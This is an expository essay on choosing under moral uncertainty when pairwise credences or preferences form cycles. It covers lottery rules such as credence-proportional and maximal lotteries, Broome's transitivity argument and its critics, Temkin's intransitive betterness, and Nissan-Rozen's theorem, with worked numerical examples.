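# Choosing by lottery when moral credences or preferences form cycles

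## The choice problem: uncertain rankings that form a cycle

Moral uncertainty is the state of being unsure which moral judgements or theories are true. Unlike uncertainty about facts, it can persist in someone who knows every relevant fact. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the money would do in either case and still not know whether eating out is permissible, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

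Most writers on the subject measure such doubt in credences. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that behaves as a probability. For example, if Alice is sure that exactly one of two theories is true and has a credence of 0.6 in one, she has a credence of 0.4 in the other. This treatment assumes that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, which some philosophers deny. Nissan-Rozen (2011), in *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, adopts the assumption openly and does not try to answer every objection to it.

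A ranking is transitive if, whenever one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third. The clearest violation is cyclic preferences, where a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever option she considers, she prefers another, so she cannot act on the advice to choose what she prefers.

### How consistent rankings produce a cycle

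A person can arrive at a cycle even if each moral view they consider is consistent. MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager who must hire one of three applicants. A is a single mother with no other options for work, B is a recent graduate from a privileged background with the best qualifications, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other options. The manager is unsure which of three moral views to trust. On the first, he should act with compassion, and the ranking is A, B, C. On the second, he should go by qualifications, and the ranking is B, C, A. On the third, he should do the most good for society, and the ranking is C, A, B. MacAskill and colleagues give him credences of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 in these views, respectively. This report's standing example uses the same rankings with credences of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25.

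| Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | A | B | C |
| 0.30 | B | C | A |
| 0.25 | C | A | B |

Write q(A,B) for the manager's credence that A is morally better than B. To find it, add the credences of the rankings that place A above B:

- q(A,B) = 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70
- q(B,C) = 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75
- q(C,A) = 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55

Each row of the table is transitive, and the manager can be certain that the true ranking is transitive too. Even so, "probably better than" is not transitive here, because A is probably better than B, B is probably better than C, and C is probably better than A. A is better than B and B is better than C only in the top row, which has a credence of 0.45. The claim that A is better than C also has a credence of 0.45, so it is less likely than its opposite.

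The strength of such a cycle is limited. Any transitive ranking makes at most two of the three claims true (A over B, B over C, C over A), so the three credences cannot add up to more than 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2, which leaves room for all of them to exceed one half. Nissan-Rozen uses the evenly balanced version, where the credence in each ranking is one third and the credence in each claim is two thirds.

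Acting on these figures by choosing whatever is most likely to be right or permissible leads to a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that this rule, called My Favourite Option, can recommend one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Nissan-Rozen treats the case as a form of the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961: a person who accepts every claim above some threshold of probability can end up accepting claims that contradict one another. A scientist can avoid the paradox by accepting nothing outright and keeping to degrees of belief. This is harder for the manager, who has to give someone the job, because accepting a moral judgement, in Nissan-Rozen's sense, means being willing to act on it.

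The problem would not arise in this form if each moral view also included numbers for how much better one applicant is than another, on a scale common to all the views. The manager could then average these numbers, weighted by his credences, and a ranking by averages cannot form a cycle. But some theories may provide only a ranking. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example. In it, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they doubt that it makes sense to ask which gap is larger.

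### Two lottery rules

One response is to choose by lottery. Each option gets a probability, and the person takes whichever option is drawn.

The credence-proportional rule, also called probability matching, gives each option a probability equal to one's credence that it is best. A is best only in the top row of the table, B only in the middle row and C only in the bottom row, so the manager hires them with probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *What about integrating this into a Monte Carlo method?*, describes a simple way to do this. One divides a scale from 0 to 100 into sections, one for each theory, in proportion to one's credence in each, then draws a random number and follows the theory whose section contains it. A draw of 50 would land on the second view in the table, so the manager would hire B.

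The other rule uses the pairwise probabilities to choose a maximal lottery, which is one that no option or other lottery beats. To compare a lottery with a rival option, we average the probabilities that the rival is better than each option the lottery might draw, weighting each by the chance of drawing that option. If the lottery might draw the rival itself, that case counts as one half. The rival beats the lottery if the average exceeds one half. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) traces the idea to Kreweras and Fishburn, and explains that a maximal lottery always exists and that linear programming finds it efficiently. In the running example, the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 0.50, B 0.10 and C 0.40. It is four times as likely to hire C as B, even though the manager thinks B is somewhat more likely than C to be the best applicant.

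The two rules also disagree where there is no cycle. If C withdraws, the manager has a credence of 0.70 that A is better and 0.30 that B is. The credence-proportional rule still randomises, giving A a probability of 0.70 and B a probability of 0.30. The maximal lottery picks A for certain, because A beats any lottery that gives B a chance. If a lottery gives B probability p, the average credence in A's favour against it is 0.5(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.5 + 0.2p, which is above 0.5 whenever p is above 0.

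When C returns, B keeps its 0.30 under the credence-proportional rule, and only A loses probability. Under the maximal lottery, B rises from 0 to 0.10, although nobody has learned anything in B's favour. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a sharper example from elections. Two out of three voters prefer one option to another, and the maximal lottery gives the loser no chance. When a third option is added and completes a cycle, the loser's probability rises to one third.

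An option that beats every other option in pairwise comparison is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century Marquis de Condorcet. When only A and B are available, A is the Condorcet winner. When all three applicants are available, there is none, because each loses to another. A Condorcet winner need not be the option most likely to be best. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, a judge is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot if she acquits him. She has a credence of 0.35 in a view that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal; 0.34 in one that ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction; and 0.31 in one that ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction. Conviction has the highest credence of being best, but a retrial is the Condorcet winner, because it beats conviction by 0.65 to 0.35 and acquittal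 by 0.69 to 0.31. The judge would therefore convict with a probability of 0.35 under the credence-proportional rule but always order a retrial under the maximal lottery.

According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), a maximal lottery in an election puts all its probability on one option exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, while the voting counterpart of the credence-proportional rule gives every option some probability in almost every election.

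### One uncertain person and many voters

Results about elections carry over because the arithmetic is the same. Suppose that instead of the manager there are a hundred voters, of whom 45 rank the applicants A, B, C, 30 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, A, B. Then q(A,B) is the share of voters who prefer A to B, which is again 0.70, and majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, a cycle in majority preference even though no voter's own ranking is cyclic. The credence-proportional rule becomes random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) describes it formally as giving each option a probability proportional to the number of voters who rank it first.

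Newberry and Ord (2021) take the comparison furthest in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They imagine an internal parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. They consider a rule called proportional chances voting, under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They distinguish this from random dictatorship because the delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise, but the two are equivalent without the bargaining.

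Credences still differ from votes, because a credence reflects how likely a person thinks a view is to be true. If the manager learned which moral view is correct, he would have no reason to keep giving weight to the others. Votes can express interests or values, and 45 people who want A and 30 who want B need not disagree about any factual or moral question. A voter whose side always loses may have a complaint of unfairness, which is one reason people find random dictatorship attractive. It is much less clear that a person with a credence of 0.25 in a moral theory treats it unfairly by setting it aside. An argument for lotteries based on fairness to voters may therefore not apply to one person's uncertainty, even though the numbers are the same.

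### Where a cycle comes from

The cycles discussed so far come from uncertainty over transitive rankings or from combining different people's preferences. A single view can also contain a cycle. Nissan-Rozen's central case is a person who discovers that her own comparative moral judgements violate transitivity. He argues that she will usually become unsure which judgements to give up, so her inconsistency becomes uncertainty like the manager's. His formal model also allows a person to give some credence to the possibility that "morally better than" is itself intransitive, although John Broome's arguments about rational preference count against accepting such a cycle as genuine.

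The source of a cycle matters because certainty affects each kind differently. The manager's cycle disappears once he becomes sure of any one ranking. The voters' cycle remains even if each voter is sure of what they want. A person who becomes certain of a cyclic view has a worse cycle than before, with all three pairwise credences equal to 1.

A cyclic view also creates a problem for the credence-proportional rule, because each option is worse than some other on such a view, so it may be that none counts as best. Suppose the manager gives a credence of 0.20 to a view on which A is better than B, B than C, and C than A, and scales his other credences down to 0.36, 0.24 and 0.20. His credences that each applicant is best now add up to 0.80, and he needs a further principle to assign the remaining 0.20. He could scale the three figures back up or divide the missing part equally, but the rule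 favours neither method. The maximal lottery uses only the pairwise credences. His credences that A is better than B, B than C, and C than A rise to 0.76, 0.80 and 0.64, and the lottery gives A a probability of about 0.43, B 0.20 and C 0.37. Those pairwise credences add up to 2.20, more than any mixture of transitive rankings allows, so they are enough to show that he takes a cyclic view seriously.

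Philosophers have responded to cycles in four main ways. Broome argues that rational preferences cannot be cyclic, because some differences between outcomes cannot justify preferring one to the other. Nissan-Rozen accepts that a conscientious person may be unable to escape a cycle, and recommends the lottery that no option is more likely than not to beat. Defenders of proportionality say people should follow each moral view in proportion to how strongly they believe it, either by a random draw or by dividing their resources. Others would choose a single option without a lottery, for instance by following the theory they find most credible or by scoring each option on its place in every ranking.

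## Broome's argument that rational preferences cannot be cyclic

The philosopher John Broome defends the transitivity of rational preferences in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His opponents are followers of David Hume, who held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) divides them into two groups. Extreme Humeans think that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. Moderate Humeans agree that no single preference is irrational, but think that some preferences are irrational to hold together. They would accept each preference in a cycle by itself but object to holding them all.

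Broome argues that this middle position is untenable. He claims that if rationality only requires preferences to be consistent with one another, transitivity rules nothing out. Anyone who wants it to rule out cycles must also accept that some individual preferences are irrational. This matters for moral uncertainty because Nissan-Rozen holds moral agents to standards of consistency and sets aside standards for the content of their judgements. If Broome is right, standards of consistency alone are not enough to make a cycle irrational.

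### Maurice's three choices

Broome's example is Maurice, who compares staying at home, visiting Rome and going mountaineering. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives his reasons:

| Maurice's options | He prefers | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Cities bore him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
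| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

These preferences form a cycle, but the reasons behind them make some sense. Maurice worries about cowardice only when he turns down the mountains to stay at home. Choosing Rome over the mountains does not trouble him because he regards it as cultured.

Maurice can defend himself by saying that the list of three outcomes is incomplete. He counts "home instead of the mountains" and "home instead of Rome" as different outcomes because only the first involves cowardice. He now has four outcomes, which he ranks without a cycle in this order: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of the mountains. Philosophers call this move individuating the outcomes more finely, or reindividuation.

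The finer description is often clearly better. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, repeats an example from Amartya Sen. A guest chooses between two desserts, and the host eats the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered both apples. These preferences look cyclic only if the description of the outcomes omits politeness.

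### How fine description empties the requirement

But anyone can make the same move. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and has no reason to give. She can still split A into "A instead of B" and "A instead of C". She then ranks "A instead of B" first, B second, C third, and "A instead of C" last, so her preferences are transitive.

Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor whose only aim is a higher return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when he could buy Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when he could buy Renault, but likes the idea of buying Fiat when he could buy Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. His preferences seem irrational, but he can make them transitive the same way Maurice did.

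Under the finer description, transitivity also requires a preference that Maurice could never express in a choice. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts a definition common among economists, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A given a choice between them, with some adjustment for indifference. Given his new ranking, Maurice must prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if the alternative to staying at home is mountaineering, then staying at home is no longer "home instead of Rome".

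Once we label every outcome with the option Maurice turned down, the three pairwise choices involve six outcomes, each appearing in only one choice. Transitivity applies only where two preferences share an outcome, so it never applies to the choices Maurice might actually face. Broome calls preferences between things a person could choose between "practical preferences". According to Mamou, Broome concludes that a Humean must accept that rationality does not constrain practical preferences at all.

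### Rational requirements of indifference

To avoid this result, Broome proposes two ways to limit which differences between outcomes can count. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes are distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under a rational requirement of indifference, a person may describe outcomes as finely as she likes, but she must be indifferent between two outcomes whose differences cannot justify a preference. Filipović points out that Broome treats the two as essentially the same condition.

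Suppose that turning down the mountains makes no difference that could justify a preference. Maurice must then be indifferent between staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down the mountains. He prefers mountaineering to staying home after turning down the mountains, so he must also prefer it to staying home after turning down Rome. But he prefers staying home after turning down Rome to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, so he must also prefer staying home after turning down Rome to mountaineering. He cannot have both preferences. The argument assumes that if someone prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z, she must prefer x to z. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, state this mixed form of transitivity separately from the ordinary one.

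Broome leaves open whether Maurice is irrational. According to Filipović, the answer depends on whether staying at home really would be cowardly. If it would, the cowardice makes that outcome worse and justifies treating it as a separate outcome. If it would not, and nothing else distinguishes the two ways of staying at home, Maurice's preferences are cyclic and he should change them.

The moderate Humean cannot accept requirements of indifference, because each one rules out a single preference on the basis of what it is a preference for, and she thinks that no single preference can be irrational. But without such requirements, transitivity places no limit on what anyone may choose, so her position is the same in practice as the extreme Humean's. Broome concludes that she must either become an extreme Humean or give up Humeanism.

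Broome's own position has a difficulty too, because it is often unclear which differences justify a preference. Filipović, drawing on José Luis Bermúdez, changes Maurice's reason for preferring the mountains to home. Maurice now expects to watch a documentary about mountains at home, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly makes the outcome worse, Herb can say the same about his hatred of certain pairings. If it does not, Broome has to explain why cowardice counts and an unpleasant feeling does not. Filipović argues that Broome's test is circular, since we need to know whether Maurice may rationally distinguish the outcomes before we can tell whether they differ in value. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a procedure for judging cases, but it gives the moderate Humean little help, because she rejects even an unclear limit on reasons.

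James Dreier has proposed a weaker test. As Mamou describes it, Maurice is rational if he cares about the relation between staying at home and the particular option he turned down. He can check this by imagining the impossible choice and asking whether he would rather stay at home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. Someone who had not noticed his preferences were cyclic, or who noticed and did not care, would fail the test.

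Mamou objects to Dreier's test with the case of Mauricette. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She would prefer mountaineering to home whatever else was available, so she fails the test, even though her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could let her split Rome into two outcomes instead of home, but then Herb would also pass if his hatred was sincere. The amended test would rule out careless preferences, but it would allow any cycle that someone was prepared to stand by.

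### Mamou's reply

Mamou argues that Broome expects decision theory to do something outside its scope. Every application of the theory begins with a description of the options and outcomes, which we assume includes everything the agent cares about. Mamou calls this assumption the relevance claim. In a textbook bet on the colour of a ball, for example, we assume that the person cares about the money but not about the colour itself.

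Maurice can say that either the description with three outcomes or the one with four is complete, but not both. His preferences are irrational if the first is complete but not if the second is. Decision theory has no rule for choosing between the descriptions, and on Mamou's view neither does moderate Humeanism, which applies only once someone has settled on a description. Moderate Humeanism is therefore neutral about limits on individuation, and Broome's argument fails where he says that a Humean must reject them. Mamou suggests that a separate theory of representation should determine which descriptions are acceptable.

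The reply works against Herb as long as he says he cares only about returns. The description with three stocks is then complete, and we can call his preferences irrational without criticising any one of them. But Herb can change his mind and say that the description left out his feelings about the pairings, and nothing in decision theory rules this out. To rule it out, a theory of representation would have to treat some differences as irrelevant even though he says he cares about them, which would be very close to a requirement of indifference.

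One of Mamou's own examples leads to the same conclusion. A disease threatens 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-third chance of saving all 600. Most would also rather take a one-third chance that nobody dies than let 400 die for certain. The two pairs of options are the same except for the wording. Mamou notes that we can call these people inconsistent only if we treat the two descriptions as equivalent. The obvious reason to treat them as equivalent is that wording cannot justify a preference between policies, and Broome says we need claims of this kind.

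Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory might seem to avoid the problem, because its recommendations do not depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. In Jeffrey's theory the desirability of staying at home is an average, where H is staying at home and C is looking like a coward:

Des(H) = P(C | H) × Des(H and C) + P(not C | H) × Des(H and not C)

Suppose home without cowardice has a desirability of 10, Rome 8, mountaineering 5, and home with cowardice 2. If Maurice thinks the two ways of staying at home are equally likely, home has a desirability of 6, and he ranks Rome first, home second and mountaineering third. Home falls to 2 if he knows he would be turning down the mountains, and rises to 10 if he knows he would be turning down Rome. The theory can represent this without a cycle. Mamou concludes that the theory still does not determine which features Maurice should include,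 and Herb could use the same formula with his hatred in place of cowardice.

Mamou concedes that an argument against Humeanism might succeed at the stage where people choose a description. The reply therefore shows only that Broome's conclusion does not follow from the axioms of decision theory alone, and the moderate Humean needs more than that. Filipović rejects Broome's, Dreier's and Mamou's solutions and suggests giving up finer individuation altogether. Transitivity would then be required in some areas of choice but not others, and Maurice could be rational with cyclic preferences. This would be of limited use to someone facing a moral cycle, who would still need to know whether transitivity is required in morality.

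### Whether betterness itself can be cyclic

Some philosophers, of whom Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels are the best known, think that a person with cyclic preferences may be right, because "better than" is not transitive. In *Sources of transitivity*, Muñoz (2022) discusses a case from Temkin's life. Temkin could buy a fireplace for $800, a somewhat better one for $1,100, or nothing. The first fireplace seemed worth $800, and the extra comfort of the second seemed worth another $300. But $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any amount of fireside comfort, so buying nothing seemed better than buying the second fireplace.

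Spectrum cases extend this pattern over many small steps. Suppose someone must suffer a year of agony. Two years of very slightly milder pain seem worse, and four years of slightly milder pain still seem worse again. After twenty such steps, the pain is a mild ache that lasts 2²⁰ years, or about a million. If each step makes things worse, transitivity implies that the ache is worse than the agony. But many people think that a mild ache of any length is better than a year of agony. Anyone who holds all these judgements has a cycle with 21 members.

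Temkin explains such cycles by saying that the value of an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. Duration might matter most when we compare neighbouring pains, and intensity when we compare the first with the last. If so, the case resembles Maurice's, and Broome could respond by including the alternative in the description of each outcome.

Muñoz shows that cycles can also arise when the value of each outcome stays fixed. Suppose the manager in the hiring example is certain that compassion, qualifications and the good of society all matter, and he thinks one applicant is better than another if she is better in most of these respects. His three rankings then give him a cycle with no uncertainty and no change of context. Muñoz also uses an invented word from the philosopher Toby Handfield. One person is "more ertnog" than another if she is at least two inches taller, or if their heights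 differ by less than two inches and she is heavier. Suppose three people are 72, 71 and 70 inches tall and weigh 60, 70 and 80 kilograms respectively. The first is more ertnog than the third, the third than the second, and the second than the first. According to Filipović, Broome gives transitivity the same status as the laws of logic, but Handfield's word is evidence that logic alone does not make every comparative transitive.

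The main reply to Temkin and Rachels is that at least one judgement in the cycle must be mistaken. If the first fireplace provides comfort worth more than $800, and the second adds comfort worth more than $300, then the second provides comfort worth more than $1,100 in total and is better than nothing. The same holds wherever a single number can represent the overall value of each outcome, since numbers cannot be ordered in a cycle. In the pain case, the last judgement is the most doubtful, because nobody can properly imagine a million years.

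This reply assumes that the different respects in which an outcome is good combine into one number. A defender of cycles can deny that, but a believable alternative is hard to find. Muñoz rejects majority rule among values, because it would let small advantages in two respects outweigh an enormous disadvantage in a third, and leaves open whether a better rule exists. Without one, the case for cyclic betterness depends almost entirely on intuitions about particular examples.

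In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that moral intuitions are too unreliable to show that moral truth is intransitive. Suppose one cloud-watcher in a million thinks she sees an alien spaceship and one in a billion really does. Only one report in a thousand is then true, so the reports are almost no evidence about whether there are spaceships. Hanson thinks moral intuition is similarly noisy, so people's judgements would sometimes form cycles even if moral truth were perfectly transitive. Since most of their judgements are transitive, he concludes that error best explains the exceptions.

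A simple model shows how easily error could produce cycles. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and a person gets each pairwise comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Her answers form a cycle if she is wrong only about A and C, or right only about A and C. The probability of a cycle is therefore e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e). With an error rate of 10%, 9% of triples would be cyclic.

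Hanson's argument is a good reason not to infer a moral cycle from a few conflicting answers, but it is weaker against the spectrum cases. If independent mistakes were responsible, most cycles would disappear when people reconsidered the same options, yet philosophers have thought about these cases for years and still feel the conflict. A shared bias, such as difficulty grasping very large numbers, would explain this better than random error. The Overcoming Bias post also claims that people's own estimates of their mistakes, corrected for overconfidence, would account for the cycles we observe, but cites no study.

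### Doubt about which differences matter

A person can accept everything Broome says about transitivity and still be unable to apply it. Nissan-Rozen treats comparative moral judgements as beliefs that come in degrees, which gives a reply to Broome. Someone who is unsure whether a difference between two outcomes matters morally is unsure how the outcomes compare, and describing them more finely does not remove that uncertainty.

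Suppose Maurice has a credence of 0.6 that refusing the mountains would be cowardly enough to make staying at home the worse choice, and a credence of 0.4 that the refusal does not matter. He should distinguish four outcomes in the first case but only three in the second, where staying at home is best. The true ranking is transitive in both cases, but if he prefers whatever is more likely to be better, he will have the preferences he started with. He will not know whether they form a cycle, because that depends on whether the refusal matters.

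The hiring example is harder for Broome, because the manager considers all three applicants at once. The manager could describe his options more finely as hiring A instead of B and C, hiring B instead of A and C, and hiring C instead of A and B. He would still have three options, and his credences would still favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. He can agree with Broome that the true ranking contains no cycle without knowing what that ranking is.

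Broome's argument gives the manager a reason not to turn these credences into cyclic preferences, but it doesn't show which of the three preferences he should give up. He may not be able to work that out by reasoning either. Dietrich and colleagues argue that reasoning can lead people to adopt attitudes that their existing ones require, but cannot guarantee that the results are consistent. If the manager reasons from preferring A to B and B to C, he will come to prefer A to C, but he may still prefer C to A.

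Nissan-Rozen at first treats transitivity as a requirement that needs no defence. Partly because of a theorem about how credences restrict preferences, he later concludes that giving it up is much less worrying in a single decision than in the search for a complete moral theory. He thinks the right response in a single decision can be to relax transitivity or the sure-thing principle, under which we should ignore states where two acts have the same outcome.

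## The argument for a lottery that no option is likely to beat

People who cannot resolve a moral cycle still have to act, and Nissan-Rozen recommends that they choose by lottery. He argues that a person in a cycle often has nothing to go on except credences about which of two acts is better. He first tries to build consistent preferences from those credences, but proves that this works only under a very restrictive condition. He also published his case for the lottery as a journal article, *Doing the best one can* (2012), which argues that in some cases of moral uncertainty a lottery is the only rational choice.

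### Why he uses only comparisons

Averaging an option's value over several moral theories requires numbers from each theory and a common scale. Most of the debate is about comparing values across theories. Ted Lockhart, for example, proposed measuring every theory's judgments of rightness on a single scale. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins lists such comparisons among the main problems for maximising expected choiceworthiness.

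Nissan-Rozen thinks a more pressing problem is how to get the numbers for even one theory. The standard method uses choices between lotteries. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. The value of B must then lie seven tenths of the way from C to A. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they fix such a scale, apart from its zero point and unit. Those axioms imply transitivity, so no scale fits a person whose comparisons form a cycle.

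Few people can find an exact numerical scale by introspection either. Most are sure that giving $2,000 to charity is better than giving $1,000, other things being equal. But they may not know whether to give $1,000 that will certainly reach a good cause or $2,000 that may not reach it. An exact scale would settle that question.

One could reply that a person in a cycle should form several hypotheses about the exact values and assign a credence to each. Nissan-Rozen asks what would count as evidence for such a hypothesis. Moral theories rarely state exact values, so the main evidence is whether the choices that follow from those values seem right, and the person is unsure about those choices.

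This is a good argument about people whose comparisons conflict, and Nissan-Rozen applies it only to them. He thinks that most people satisfy Savage's axioms most of the time, and that anyone who can assign comparable values should maximise expected moral value. He later argued, in *Against moral hedging* (Nissan-Rozen 2015), that comparisons of moral value between theories are meaningless.

### The two conditions

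In Savage's framework, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and a probability p measures how likely each state is. Nissan-Rozen adds credences q, which measure how likely one act or outcome is to be morally better than another. He keeps q separate from p, which covers only uncertainty about facts. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes no two acts are exactly equal in moral value.

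His Likelihood of Betterness condition connects credences to preferences. A person should prefer whichever act she thinks is more likely to be better, and be indifferent if the two are equally likely to be better. In symbols, where a ≽ b means that she prefers a to b or is indifferent between them:

a ≽ b if and only if q(a,b) ≥ q(b,a)

Nissan-Rozen defends this as a limit on what a moral theory can sensibly recommend, not as a requirement of rationality or a moral rule. If someone has considered everything she knows and still thinks a is more likely to be better than b, advice to choose b will not motivate her to do so. The underlying idea, which he calls the motivational demand, is that a theory meant to guide people should recommend acts that a morally motivated person would be willing to perform.

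The obvious objection is that the stakes matter too. Someone may be almost sure that early abortion is permissible, but also think that if it is wrong, it is very wrong, whereas avoiding it would be at most a small mistake. It may then be reasonable for her to avoid it. Nissan-Rozen agrees that she should reason this way if she can. He says his condition is for people who remain uncertain after using whatever partial information they have about moral value.

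Even with that answer, Nissan-Rozen's rule works badly for people who have some idea of the stakes but no exact numbers, and such people are probably common. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.49 that a is better than b, and believes that if a is better, it is far better. Her belief about the size of the difference doesn't affect how likely a is to be better, so it gives her no reason to change the 0.49. The condition therefore requires her to choose b, without using her information about the stakes.

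His Expectation of Betterness condition covers acts whose outcomes are uncertain. To find q(a,b), set aside the states in which a and b lead to the same outcome. In each remaining state s, take the credence that a's outcome is better than b's, and average these credences using the probabilities of the states as weights:

q(a,b) = Σ p(s) × q(a(s), b(s)) ÷ Σ p(s)

Both sums run over the states in which the outcomes a(s) and b(s) differ.

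Nissan-Rozen gives an example with four states, whose probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The first act leads to A, B, C and B in these states, and the second leads to B, C, A and B. The person has credences of 0.7 that A is better than B, 0.8 that B is better than C, and 0.9 that A is better than C. The last state can be ignored because both acts lead to B. Her credence that the first act is better is therefore (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.47, so she should prefer the second.

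Nissan-Rozen regards this condition as a genuine principle of rationality. It extends the sure-thing principle to credences about betterness.

### The theorem

Now suppose a person's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Nissan-Rozen proves that she can meet both of his conditions if and only if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C,

q(A,C) = q(A,B) + q(B,C) − ½

Subtracting one half from each credence makes the equation easier to read. The excess over one half for A against C must equal the excess for A against B plus the excess for B against C, just as distances along a line add up.

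To see why the equation is necessary, take three equally likely states and compare the first two acts in this table.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | A | B | C |
| g | B | C | A |
| h | C | A | B |

Both f and g give each outcome a probability of one third, so they have the same expected utility whatever the utilities of A, B and C. Anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms must therefore be indifferent between them. The Likelihood condition then requires q(f,g) to be one half. The Expectation condition requires q(f,g) to be the average of q(A,B), q(B,C) and q(C,A), so these three credences must add up to 1.5. Replacing q(C,A) with 1 − q(A,C) and rearranging gives the equation.

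For the other direction, Nissan-Rozen constructs a utility function that gives the worst outcome a utility of one half and every other outcome a utility equal to the credence that it is better than the worst one. If the equation holds, the credence that one outcome is better than another is one half plus the difference between their utilities. The act more likely to be better is then always the one with the higher expected utility, and expected utilities cannot form a cycle.

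Credences that look harmless can easily break the equation. Let q(A,B) and q(B,C) both be 0.6, and let q(A,C) be 0.9. The outcomes form no cycle, since A is probably better than B and C, and B is probably better than C. But the equation requires q(A,C) to be 0.7. With these credences, q(f,g) is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.43, so the person prefers g to f. The same calculation shows that she prefers h to g, and f to h. Her preferences over the three acts are therefore cyclic, even though each act gives A, B and C an equal chance.

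The equation also restricts how confident a person can be. The credences q(A,B) and q(B,C) cannot both be above 0.75, because q(A,C) would then be above 1. With four outcomes in order, the three credences in neighbouring comparisons cannot all exceed two thirds. With n outcomes, the neighbouring credences cannot all exceed n ÷ 2(n − 1), which approaches one half as n grows.

Nissan-Rozen concludes that, in the limit, a person who meets his conditions must be morally indifferent between all acts except the best and the worst, but this is too strong. Suppose there are 101 outcomes, evenly spaced on the utility scale. The credence that each is better than the next one down is 0.505, which is low but still enough for a strict preference. The credence that the best outcome is better than the middle one is 0.75. The theorem does rule out confidence in many neighbouring comparisons at once, which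 is still troubling. Someone who is certain that one death is better than two, and two better than three, already violates the equation.

### What someone could give up

Nissan-Rozen illustrates the problem with a choice that could lead to the deaths of 100, 200 or 400 people, the populations of three villages. The person choosing is certain that fewer deaths are better. She has three acts, which the thesis labels differently:

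| Act | Deaths in state 1 (probability 4/9) | Deaths in state 2 (3/9) | Deaths in state 3 (2/9) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Y | 100 | 400 | 400 | 267 |
| Z | 200 | 100 | 400 | 211 |

Under the Expectation condition, she has a credence of 5/9 that X is better than Y, 4/7 that Y is better than Z, and 3/5 that Z is better than X. Her credences form a cycle, although she has no doubts about how to rank the outcomes.

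She could remove the cycle by becoming less certain. She could lower to 0.75 both her credence that 100 deaths are better than 200 and her credence that 200 are better than 400, while remaining certain that 100 are better than 400. The equation would then hold, and she would prefer Z to X and X to Y. But if she imagines a fourth outcome, in which all 700 people die, she can keep these credences only by being indifferent between 400 deaths and 700. To avoid this indifference, she has to lower her confidence again, and she may have to do so each time she thinks of another outcome.

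Nissan-Rozen considers whether she might instead reject one of his assumptions, that degrees of moral confidence behave like probabilities. He doubts that this would help, because the proof uses differences between degrees of confidence, and a similar result should follow as long as confidence has an upper and a lower limit.

She could also treat moral judgements as desires or plans rather than beliefs. She would then need an account of how to reason from inconsistent desires to consistent ones, and Nissan-Rozen knows of none. He adds that if there is a correct way to revise desires, she can be unsure what it is, and the same theorem would then apply to her credences about it.

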